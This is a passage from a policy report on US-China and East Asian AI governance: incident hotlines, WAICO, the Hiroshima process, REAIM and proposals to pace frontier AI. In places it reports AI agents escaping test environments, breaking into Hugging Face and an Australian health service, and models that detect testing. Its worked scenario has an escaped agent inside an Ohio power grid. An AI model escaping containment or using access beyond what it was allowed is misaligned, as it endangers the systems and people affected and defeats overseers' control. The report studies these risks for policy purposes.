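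Bessent gave the most detail, in a television interview on November 20. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would require human involvement when an AI program chooses a route for a supply convoy. The second might allow a ship's guns to fire at incoming missiles automatically.

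China has not confirmed the military pledge, so for now it is safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation. The 2024 nuclear statement was firmer because both governments published it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November 28, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the new pledge would work.

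The presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include AI. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel needs

Some people have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. That hotline, which opened in 1963, was a pair of teleprinters. It worked because the two governments settled the details before they needed it. They agreed on the equipment and the encryption, and operators sent test messages every hour. In 1971 the governments also promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

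An AI channel between the two countries needs a threshold for which incidents to report. If the threshold is too low, officials will get more reports of minor chatbot failures than they can handle, and if it is too high, the warning will come after the damage. A threshold based only on harm would miss a model that has escaped but has not yet caused harm.

Each government also needs named people who are on duty day and night, understand AI and can reach their leaders. A line doesn't help if nobody answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

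Officials need a way to check that a message is genuine, because AI can imitate a minister's voice and a third party might benefit from a false alarm. The usual solution is an encrypted link with codes that both sides exchange in advance.

Finally, the two sides need to agree on what happens after an alert. For example, the sender might have to provide technical evidence within a few hours, and the recipient might have to confirm receipt and hold off on retaliating as long as the evidence points to an accident.

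In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries have no shared criteria for notifying each other and no shared idea of how to respond, so a technical failure could look like an attack. Some people in Beijing see the same gaps. A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reprinted by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

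### How an alert could go wrong

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai is training an agent to find flaws in software. The agent breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, and gets into an Ohio electricity company's network. It is only looking for more computing power, but it could now switch off substations.

1. At two in the morning, engineers in Shanghai notice that the agent has escaped. The September texts commit the two governments and say nothing about laboratories, so the engineers have no duty under them to report it. Their managers may hope to fix the problem quietly.

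2. Officials in Beijing find out a few hours later and have to decide whether this is an "AI incident". Nothing has broken. One official wants to warn the Americans at once, while another thinks that a warning would be an admission of guilt.

3. They decide to send a warning but do not know whom to contact. Bessent negotiated the channel, but the US Treasury does not protect power stations.

4. By now the company in Ohio has found an intruder that is operating from China. The United States has accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American infrastructure to prepare for a war, so its officials suspect the same again.

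5. The warning arrives, and the Americans must check that the Chinese government really sent it. They must also decide whether to believe it, because a government whose hackers had been caught could send exactly the same message.

6. The Americans ask for proof. The best proof would be the agent's activity records and a way to shut it down, but these would reveal how the laboratory trains its models and which American systems it can enter. Nothing in the September texts requires China to hand them over, or the United States to wait for them.

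The fifth step is the hardest to improve with better procedures. State hackers already use AI agents to do most of the work in some spying campaigns, so an intrusion by an AI could be an accident, an attack or an operation that has gone further than its planners intended. A government that wanted others to believe its warnings would need a record of honest warnings about smaller incidents.

The United States could equally have to send the warning. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, the White House would have faced the same choices as Beijing in the example. A channel between only China and the United States would not have warned Australia of the real incident.

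Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes that the two governments start with "selective sharing". They would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, including ones already public, and add more detailed rules later. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports his remarks from a discussion in Washington in October. Discussing public incidents would reveal few secrets, and the officials would learn whom to call. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, suggests that the two countries hold exercises on AI emergencies, jointly or in parallel. An afternoon's exercise on a case like the one in Ohio would expose most of the gaps.

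### What Chinese experts want from the talks

Chinese specialists welcomed the May announcement but expected little from it. Xiao called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommended narrow subjects in which both countries clearly share a risk. She mentioned exchanges on how to test models and a common vocabulary for risks, and warned that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the think tank close to the security services, was more ambitious, arguing that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the world towards effective rules.

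Cai Cuihong of Fudan University stressed conditions the most. She supports exchanges on incidents, testing methods and deepfake detection, but said China would not accept a passive role in rules "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, cloud services, open-source models and scientific exchange.

Her warning reflects a common Chinese complaint about export controls, that the United States asks for cooperation on safety while trying to hold back China's AI industry. An official who believes this will suspect that an American proposal for safety tests is another way to slow China down.

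AI Safety in China points out that these experts influence the debate at home but do not speak for the government. Many also specialise in relations with the United States, which gives them professional reasons to favour dialogue. But in the autumn, after speaking to people on both sides, the official commentary account Yuyuan Tantian similarly found that the prospects for cooperation were better than a few months before. One of the people it spoke to, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, thought that California could build trust with China first while the federal government moved more slowly.

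### Should the United States trade chips for safety?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith. He wants the talks to stay narrow and the United States to keep tight controls on chips. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment are more hopeful about cooperation on particular risks, but they too warn against trading chips for safety promises.

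Carnegie's warning is well founded because a country can break a promise to test its models at any time, but nobody can take back chips that have already been delivered. Suppose the United States sold China 100,000 advanced chips in return for such a promise. If China stopped testing after a year, it could still use the chips to train more dangerous models than before.

The best argument on the other side, which Graylin heard in Shanghai, is that companies short of computing power test their models less thoroughly. But the United States could address this without selling any chips, for instance by sharing test results or giving Chinese researchers supervised access to computers used only for testing.

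The chips that Washington is willing to sell China may not be worth much as a concession. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. He thought this was because China was building up its own chip industry. China would probably concede more for Nvidia's best chips, but those are the ones the United States least wants it to have.

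Events in November suggest that talks can continue without a deal on chips. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, including on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later Xi met Trump as planned and called for more coordination on AI safety. In 2024 the dispute over chips took up much of a one-day meeting that led to no second round. The difference may be that China has more to gain from talking now that the two countries are also negotiating over tariffs, so it could still lose patience with the chip restrictions.

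McGuire's distrust is a stronger objection to limits on training than to incident alerts. If one side cheated on a training limit, the limit would be dangerous for the side that kept it. An incident alert requires much less trust, because a government whose model is out of control in a rival's power grid has its own reasons to prevent a war. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that safety talks also give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Beijing can learn about the United States in the same way.

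James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, does not think arms control is the right model for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms negotiators would need. He considers standards and guidelines more realistic. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie wants specialists to exchange information about problems that both countries have, such as models that detect when somebody is testing them and test environments that fail to contain a model. He expects a relationship that is "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

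Technical exchanges of this kind carry some risk, because a method for testing whether a model can attack a network also shows how to build one that can. Methods for containing a model are safer to share, and the United States would benefit if Chinese laboratories used them. Sheehan and Chan hoped the November meeting would turn the talks into a regular dialogue and give the two sides a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting and Bessent's interview mention no progress on either goal.

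As Abiri points out, even a working channel for incident reports would be useful only once something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss the more difficult question of what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent has put pre-release testing on the American agenda, but neither government yet requires its own companies to test their models for dangerous abilities.

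## Which international bodies and agreements do East Asian governments support?

China works mainly through the United Nations and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), its new organisation in Shanghai. Japan promotes a voluntary code of conduct through the G7, and South Korea has hosted summits on AI safety and on military AI. All three countries meet at the UN and in the trade forum APEC, the only one of these bodies that includes Taiwan. None of these bodies can inspect a laboratory or stop a company from releasing a model.

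### How China's proposal became an organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before Britain held the first AI safety summit. It called for testing AI according to its level of risk and keeping it under human control, and it opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. It also said that countries should respect one another's sovereignty when they deploy AI, and that they should develop AI as a public good within the UN framework. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, traces WAICO to these last two principles.

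The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 had much more detail on safety. Its 13 proposals included shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a global framework for sharing threat information, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. But China issued it in the name of the World AI Conference, not directly from the central government, and named no agency to carry it out, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*.

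Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation at the same conference. No country had publicly committed to joining before July 16, 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The founders included China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on July 30 and 31 (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

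Japan, South Korea, North Korea and Mongolia are not among the 37 signatories in SESEC's list. Taiwan has no realistic way to join, because membership is open to states and China does not accept that Taiwan is one. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and people. The population figure looks too high, because the countries have about 3.3 billion people in total, or 40% of the world's population. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

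### What WAICO can do

The agreement gives WAICO four purposes and six functions, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece. One purpose is to address AI risks together and promote safe and trustworthy AI. The other three are about access to AI, cooperation and fair conditions for development. The functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, aligning national rules and technical standards, and building open-source software. None of the six functions is specifically about safety, although work on rules and standards could include it. They also omit the shared safety tests and threat warnings from the 2025 plan. The agreement restricts WAICO to civilian AI.

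Xi's promises at the opening of the conference had the same emphasis. He said China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, set up AI centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). A government with few AI engineers will probably find these more useful than a framework for frontier risks.

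A council of member states will make WAICO's decisions, by consensus if possible. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 37 members, a meeting would need 25 of them, and 17 votes could carry a decision. Magliveras mentions no Chinese veto, but China, as host, will have more influence than its single vote gives it. He also points out a weakness: the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so WAICO could begin work with three members and no certainty about when the rest would follow.

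The size of WAICO's budget is undecided. The council will set each member's yearly contribution on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and may consider members' ability to pay. WAICO can also earn money from its projects and accept gifts from companies and individuals if the council approves them. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund the organisation that aligns its customers' technical standards. The agreement forbids gifts that would distort WAICO's purposes, but the council would have to decide which gifts would do so.

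UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence helped China present WAICO as a supplement to the UN. But WAICO is an independent organisation, and Magliveras expects any rules it produced would carry weight in UN discussions.

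### Japan's Hiroshima AI Process

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process when it hosted the G7 in May 2023. By the end of that year, the G7 countries had agreed on guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, and on a code of conduct for developers. Under the code, developers should take 11 kinds of action, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly on their models and helping people recognise AI-generated content. They should also pay attention to CBRN misuse, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list of frontier dangers that Japan helped negotiate for the G7 is more specific than the one in its cabinet's later first basic plan.

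The code is voluntary. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, launched a scheme in which organisations report publicly on how they follow the code, and it published the first 19 reports that May. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found 24 reports by late November 2025, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Japanese participants included NTT, Fujitsu and SoftBank, and American participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. South Korea's only report came from Fayston Preparatory School, and Naver, Samsung and LG had none. Chinese developers cannot take part, because the scheme is open only to organisations based in countries that belong to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that have adopted the OECD's AI principles.

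Organisations answer 39 questions on subjects such as how they test models and handle incidents. Many described increasingly sophisticated ways of finding and reducing risks, including attacking their own systems, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. But the answers are hard to compare. Microsoft's report is 60 pages and Anthropic's is 10. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined that with information on particular models, and one focused on its models. Some skipped questions they considered irrelevant.

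The OECD confirms that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but it does not check whether the answers are true (OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*). A customer can learn from a report whether a developer claims to test for biological misuse, but not whether the tests are any good. The scheme may be most useful inside companies, since Bogen and colleagues found that answering the questions helped some companies coordinate their risk management.

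The OECD launched a simpler version in May 2026, with different questions for companies that develop models and companies that only use them. More than 50 organisations promised to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral (OECD (2026)). Anthropic was not on that first list. A large share of the organisations were small French firms, so participation may grow without governments learning much more about frontier models.

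Japan has had more success recruiting countries. In May 2024 it set up a Friends Group for governments that support the Hiroshima AI Process, and the group had 66 members by March 2026, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*. Membership requires very little, and members carry out even the group's 2026 action plan "on a voluntary basis" (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group).

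### The Seoul summit and what came after

South Korea's main contribution was the second AI summit, which it hosted with Britain in May 2024. The EU and ten countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, signed the leaders' declaration, but China did not (The Washington Times (2024)).

The companies' promises mattered more. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including South Korea's Naver and Samsung and China's Zhipu, but no Japanese company. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, specifying the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that point.

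This promise would have been the strictest rule on frontier AI anywhere if governments had been able to enforce it, but they could not, and the companies set their own limits. Naver published its framework within weeks and said it would reassess its most capable models every three months, or sooner if their abilities grew sixfold. Zhipu had published nothing by the deadline in February 2025. Some Western signatories have since weakened their promises to pause.

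Later summits moved away from safety, as their names suggest. *Economic Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI Safety Summit in Britain, the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. The Paris summit's final statement was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI. China, Japan and South Korea signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. American officials objected to what they saw as excessive regulation, and Britain said the text did not do enough on national security and global governance. China has been more comfortable with the summits since their hosts began to talk more about development.

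### Testing models without China

The Seoul summit also led to an international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". China is not a member, although CnAISDA presents itself as a counterpart to the institutes.

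In one joint exercise, members tested models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean and Mandarin, and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. Chinese testers could have helped with the Mandarin, and their absence matters more for open-weight models, because the best ones are Chinese and people use them worldwide. But members have reason to be careful about sharing their test methods, because some of China's testers also train models.

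### Who signed up to rules on military AI?

South Korea and the Netherlands also lead REAIM, a process on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. At its first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a call to action that committed them to very little. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists the call alongside a separate American declaration from the same month, which Japan and South Korea endorsed but China did not.

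South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024. The resulting Blueprint for Action was more specific, and said that humans should stay in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons. About 60 countries endorsed it, including Japan, South Korea and the United States. China sent a delegation but declined to endorse it. Two months later Xi and Biden affirmed much the same point on nuclear weapons, so China probably objected to something else in the text or to the forum itself.

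At the third REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. South Korea did, but the United States and China refused. Without the two countries that have the most advanced military AI, REAIM can now do little more than develop standards that they might adopt later. China's two refusals also make it less surprising that Beijing has not confirmed the promise on military AI that Bessent described in November.

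### Where China still meets America's allies

China, Japan, South Korea and the United States all signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit in November 2023. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intentional or not. It is more direct about the danger than any later text that all four have signed.

The Bletchley summit also produced the *International AI Safety Report*. China, Japan and South Korea have all nominated experts to advise on it. The report gives their governments a common description of the evidence without committing them to a policy, which is probably why it has continued while the summits changed direction.

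The UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries with AI that July, and each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed on terms for a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which China had called for in its 2025 action plan. By the time the Dialogue first met in July 2026, the American position had changed, and the Trump administration had voted against appointing the panel's members. Magliveras doubts that either body will lead to binding rules, because no government has proposed a treaty as part of them.

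APEC includes all four East Asian governments and the United States. Its members issued a statement on AI in Chengdu on July 24, 2026, eight days after the WAICO signing. *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026), the text on the Cyberspace Administration of China's website, commends "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches", which is American language, and encourages support for open-source models with "strong security assurance", which suits China. Members also agreed to train people, make it easier to move data across borders and share good practice.

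The Chengdu statement avoids one disagreement through translation. The English text uses "secure" and "security" but never "safety", while the Chinese text uses *anquan* in the same places, which Chinese readers can take to mean both security and safety. Neither version mentions human control, CBRN misuse or catastrophic risk. APEC is an economic forum, so this omission does not prove that its members have stopped worrying about these issues. But Xi had called for human control of AI a week earlier, and his officials either did not ask for the phrase in Chengdu or failed to get it included.

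In Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, APEC's leaders adopted a general declaration (Xinhua's *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026)) and a statement on harnessing digital and emerging technologies for employment and prosperity (Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026)). Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparations, said members had also discussed "the safe deployment and responsible application of AI" (AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026)).

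### Are two camps forming?

The record of the four East Asian governments and the United States looks like this:

| | China | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
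| Hiroshima Friends Group | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Network of safety institutes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| WAICO | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| APEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Japan and South Korea made the same choice in every row, and they differed from China in five of the eight. They also differed from the United States on the Paris statement. Taiwan's column reflects its exclusion from these bodies and agreements more than its preferences.

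Outside East Asia, countries are much less clearly divided between WAICO and the Hiroshima Friends Group. Eight of WAICO's 37 signatories were already in the Friends Group in October 2025, according to the member list in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025). They are Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Serbia and Vietnam. The group then had 57 countries, or about 30% of the UN's members, so 37 countries picked at random would have included about 11 Friends Group members. The actual overlap of eight is a little lower, but two hostile blocs would have no members in common.

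Several governments worked with both Japan and China on AI within a few months. Ministers from Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia attended the Friends Group's meeting in Tokyo in March 2026, and Brazil sent an observer. All five countries signed the WAICO agreement that July. Japan offered AI support to five Central Asian countries in December 2025 (Adnkronos' *Japan, 5 Central Asian Nations Adopt Joint Declaration at 1st Summit* (2025)), and four of them became WAICO founders. Thailand has joined only Japan's group, but a senior official in its digital ministry said in 2025 that the country would not take sides (The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025)).

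The best evidence for two camps comes from the richest countries. No G7 or OECD member has signed the WAICO agreement, so nearly all the countries that can build or test frontier models are on one side, with China on the other. Most countries in both camps, however, are users of AI.

Belonging to both groups also requires little of a member, so joint membership is only weak evidence of neutrality. Kenya belongs to the Friends Group, WAICO and the network of institutes, and its case shows how far the bodies complement each other. If its government wanted to know whether a Chinese open-weight model was safe to use in Swahili in its hospitals, WAICO could help train the staff and the network could help design the tests. The OECD would have no report on the model, because the Chinese developer cannot file one. If the tests found a dangerous flaw, no international body could make the developer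 fix it.

Choosing would become harder if WAICO adopted technical standards that conflicted with those of the G7 countries. A ministry in Jakarta might then have to decide which standard a hospital's AI must meet, which could determine whether the hospital buys from Chinese or American companies. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will encourage real variety in standards or lead its members to adopt Chinese ones in practice. The first standards its council approves, and the share of them that began as TC260 drafts, would be better evidence of this than the number of signatories.

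## Would East Asian governments agree to slow AI development?

None of the four governments is likely to slow AI development alone. In September 2026, China's government rebuffed an American proposal for slower development that also called for continued limits on China's access to chips. South Korean experts wanted their country to build frontier AI first. A limit that applied to everyone could still suit some of the four governments, but the US government has not proposed one.

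### What the American companies asked for

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress in frontier AI. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed it, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Hassabis added that the details needed working through.

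In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing AI development. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. The second was his alarm at OpenAI's July incident, in which about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *Why AI needs more time*, an opinion article in The Korea Herald (McKinney and Haggard, 2026). Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

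Amodei asked frontier companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. He asked companies in democracies to agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He also asked democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He did not specify a speed, but thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

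ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists possible agreements with China that Amodei described, in order of increasing difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a still harder one would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. But Amodei wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

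The essay is separate from "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter signed by 1,134 employees of leading AI companies. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask it to start slowing AI. On November 30, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed American legislation that would include a speed limit. So East Asian governments were responding to a call for slower progress under continued American leadership, not for a halt.

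### China's answer

On September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about an essay by Anthropic's CEO that described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports both reactions. Guo's answer rules out cooperation on the essay's terms, but he did not say whether China would accept a limit that treated China and the United States equally.

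On the same day, TC260 published version 3.0 of its safety framework, with a warning that AI's self-improvement might outpace human control. Chinese officials therefore share at least one of the worries behind Amodei's proposal. The proposal also reached Chinese safety specialists, and Concordia AI (2026) covered it in a September 23 briefing, along with the framework and the upcoming talks with Washington.

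Outside analysts mostly think China rejected a pause because of who was asking for it. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The News International that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (*Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, thinks Beijing wants an equal say in setting international AI standards. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

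Some Chinese experts oppose slowing AI development on any terms. Gao Wen, who directs a large state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2 that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy, not to hold back the technology. Gao does not speak for the government, but his view is closer to the government's record than the scientists' warnings are.

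Washington also has not tested Beijing's willingness by making an offer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the US Treasury said in early September that America could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Lee reports that before meeting Xi that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Trump's claim is weak evidence of China's position, but Beijing has little reason to volunteer for a limit that the American president opposes.

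### South Korea: build first, slow later

On October 1, South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee held a seminar on the American call. Industry representatives and experts there argued that South Korea would lose competitiveness if it slowed down alone while the major powers carried on (Seo [서효빈], 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*).

Kim Sung-hoon, the head of Upstage, went furthest, saying that slowing development at home could lock in Korea's gap with the global technology giants and deepen its dependence on them. He said Korea should first acquire AI that can improve itself, then consider slowing down in line with global safeguards. Upstage is one of the three teams left in the national model project, so a slowdown would hurt it directly.

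Kim's order of steps makes sense for one company but would be dangerous as a general rule. If every country waited until it had self-improving AI to discuss limits, all of them would reach the most dangerous stage before any slowed down.

Other speakers were more worried about safety, though none of them proposed that Korea pause AI development. Choi Dae-seon of Soongsil University said that the categories in Korean law, including the one based on computing power, could not deal adequately with frontier AI, whose risks are hard to predict. Lee Han-ul of the security company AIM Intelligence wanted Korea to be able to evaluate and control models independently while also pursuing international coordination. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's day-to-day head, concluded that a country that wants to be one of the top three needs safe frontier AI.

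### What Japan and Taiwan have at stake

Neither Japan nor Taiwan has a frontier developer to slow down, so they could contribute by supporting a joint limit. Japan helped negotiate a G7 code under which developers should watch for models that train other models, and a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves would build on that. But Japan's government wants AI to make up for a shortage of workers and relies on American models to defend its networks. It would be unlikely to back a limit that Washington opposed.

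A cap on new data centres would cut orders for Taiwan's chips, its most valuable export, and for South Korea's memory chips. A rule that made developers wait before using a new model to build the next one would cost the chipmakers much less. The governments in Taipei and Seoul could therefore support a waiting rule and oppose a cap, even if they thought both would make the world safer.

### The scientists who want a ban

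The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, goes much further than Amodei. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Its East Asian signatories include Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

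Their signatures show that a ban has respectable support within Chinese science, but they don't show how common that support is. Zeng Yi had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but only about a quarter of respondents to his own team's survey supported the pause.

### What a six-month pause would do

Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. An example with invented numbers shows why, and why other factors may matter too.

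A country's AI can be measured in months of progress at the leader's usual speed. In this example, the leader is at 100 and the follower is at 94, six months behind. The leader pauses for six months while the follower carries on. An independent follower makes its own discoveries at the leader's usual speed. A dependent follower can only reproduce what the leader has made public, and takes six months to do so.

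| | Start | After the six-month pause | Six months later, if the leader resumes | Six months later, if the leader stays paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 100 | 106 | 100 |
| Independent follower | 94 | 100 | 106 | 106 |
| Dependent follower | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In both cases, the leader loses its whole lead during the pause, because even a dependent follower still has six months of the leader's work to copy. An independent follower stays level once the leader resumes, or overtakes it if the pause goes on. A dependent follower can't overtake the leader however long the pause lasts, because it runs out of work to copy, and the leader regains its six-month lead after resuming. The leader would do better still against a dependent follower if it kept its latest work secret before pausing.

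China is probably somewhere between the two. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on another model's answers. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations were groundless and that many AI companies use distillation. Chinese laboratories also publish their own methods. If the follower could still advance at half the usual speed with nothing left to copy, it would reach 103 after a year-long pause, three months ahead of the leader.

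*America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, since the case for involving China assumes that China would otherwise overtake it. A short slowdown may be possible, because a six-month lead would allow a six-month pause or a year at half speed. But the measured gap between publicly available models is about three to seven months, and Amodei wants an extra year or two. He cannot have that much time without China's agreement unless Chinese progress depends almost entirely on American work.

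If both countries paused in the example, they would stay at 100 and 94, so China would be accepting second place for the time being. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* compares this with the Soviet Union, which was slightly behind the United States in the means of delivering nuclear weapons when the two countries began arms talks. A freeze that preserved a small American advantage could still be better for the Soviet Union than a race it might lose badly. By the same logic, a joint pause would appeal to China if it expected self-improving AI to widen the gap, and much less if it expected to catch up.

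A ceiling would be more attractive to the follower than a simultaneous stop. If both sides agreed to stop at 106, the leader would get there in six months and the follower in twelve, and they would then be equal. That would address the Chinese complaint about being locked into second place, but the United States would have to agree to give up its lead.

### Why a small country might join but not go first

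In another invented example, an AI disaster would cost South Korea 1,000 units of money and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year. Korean developers add very little to that risk, but they would lose customers by slowing down.

| | Chance of disaster | Expected loss from disaster | Cost of slowing | Total cost to South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows | 1% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Only South Korea slows | 0.99% | 9.9 | 2 | 11.9 |
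| Everyone slows | 0.5% | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Everyone except South Korea slows | 0.51% | 5.1 | 0 | 5.1 |

South Korea would lose by slowing alone but gain from a joint limit, so the speakers in Seoul could oppose the first and support the second without contradicting themselves. But the last row shows that once everyone else has agreed, South Korea would do slightly better by staying out. The other countries could change that by reserving something valuable for members, such as early access to the best models. They could also set the limit high enough that it wouldn't affect Korean developers until they reached the frontier.

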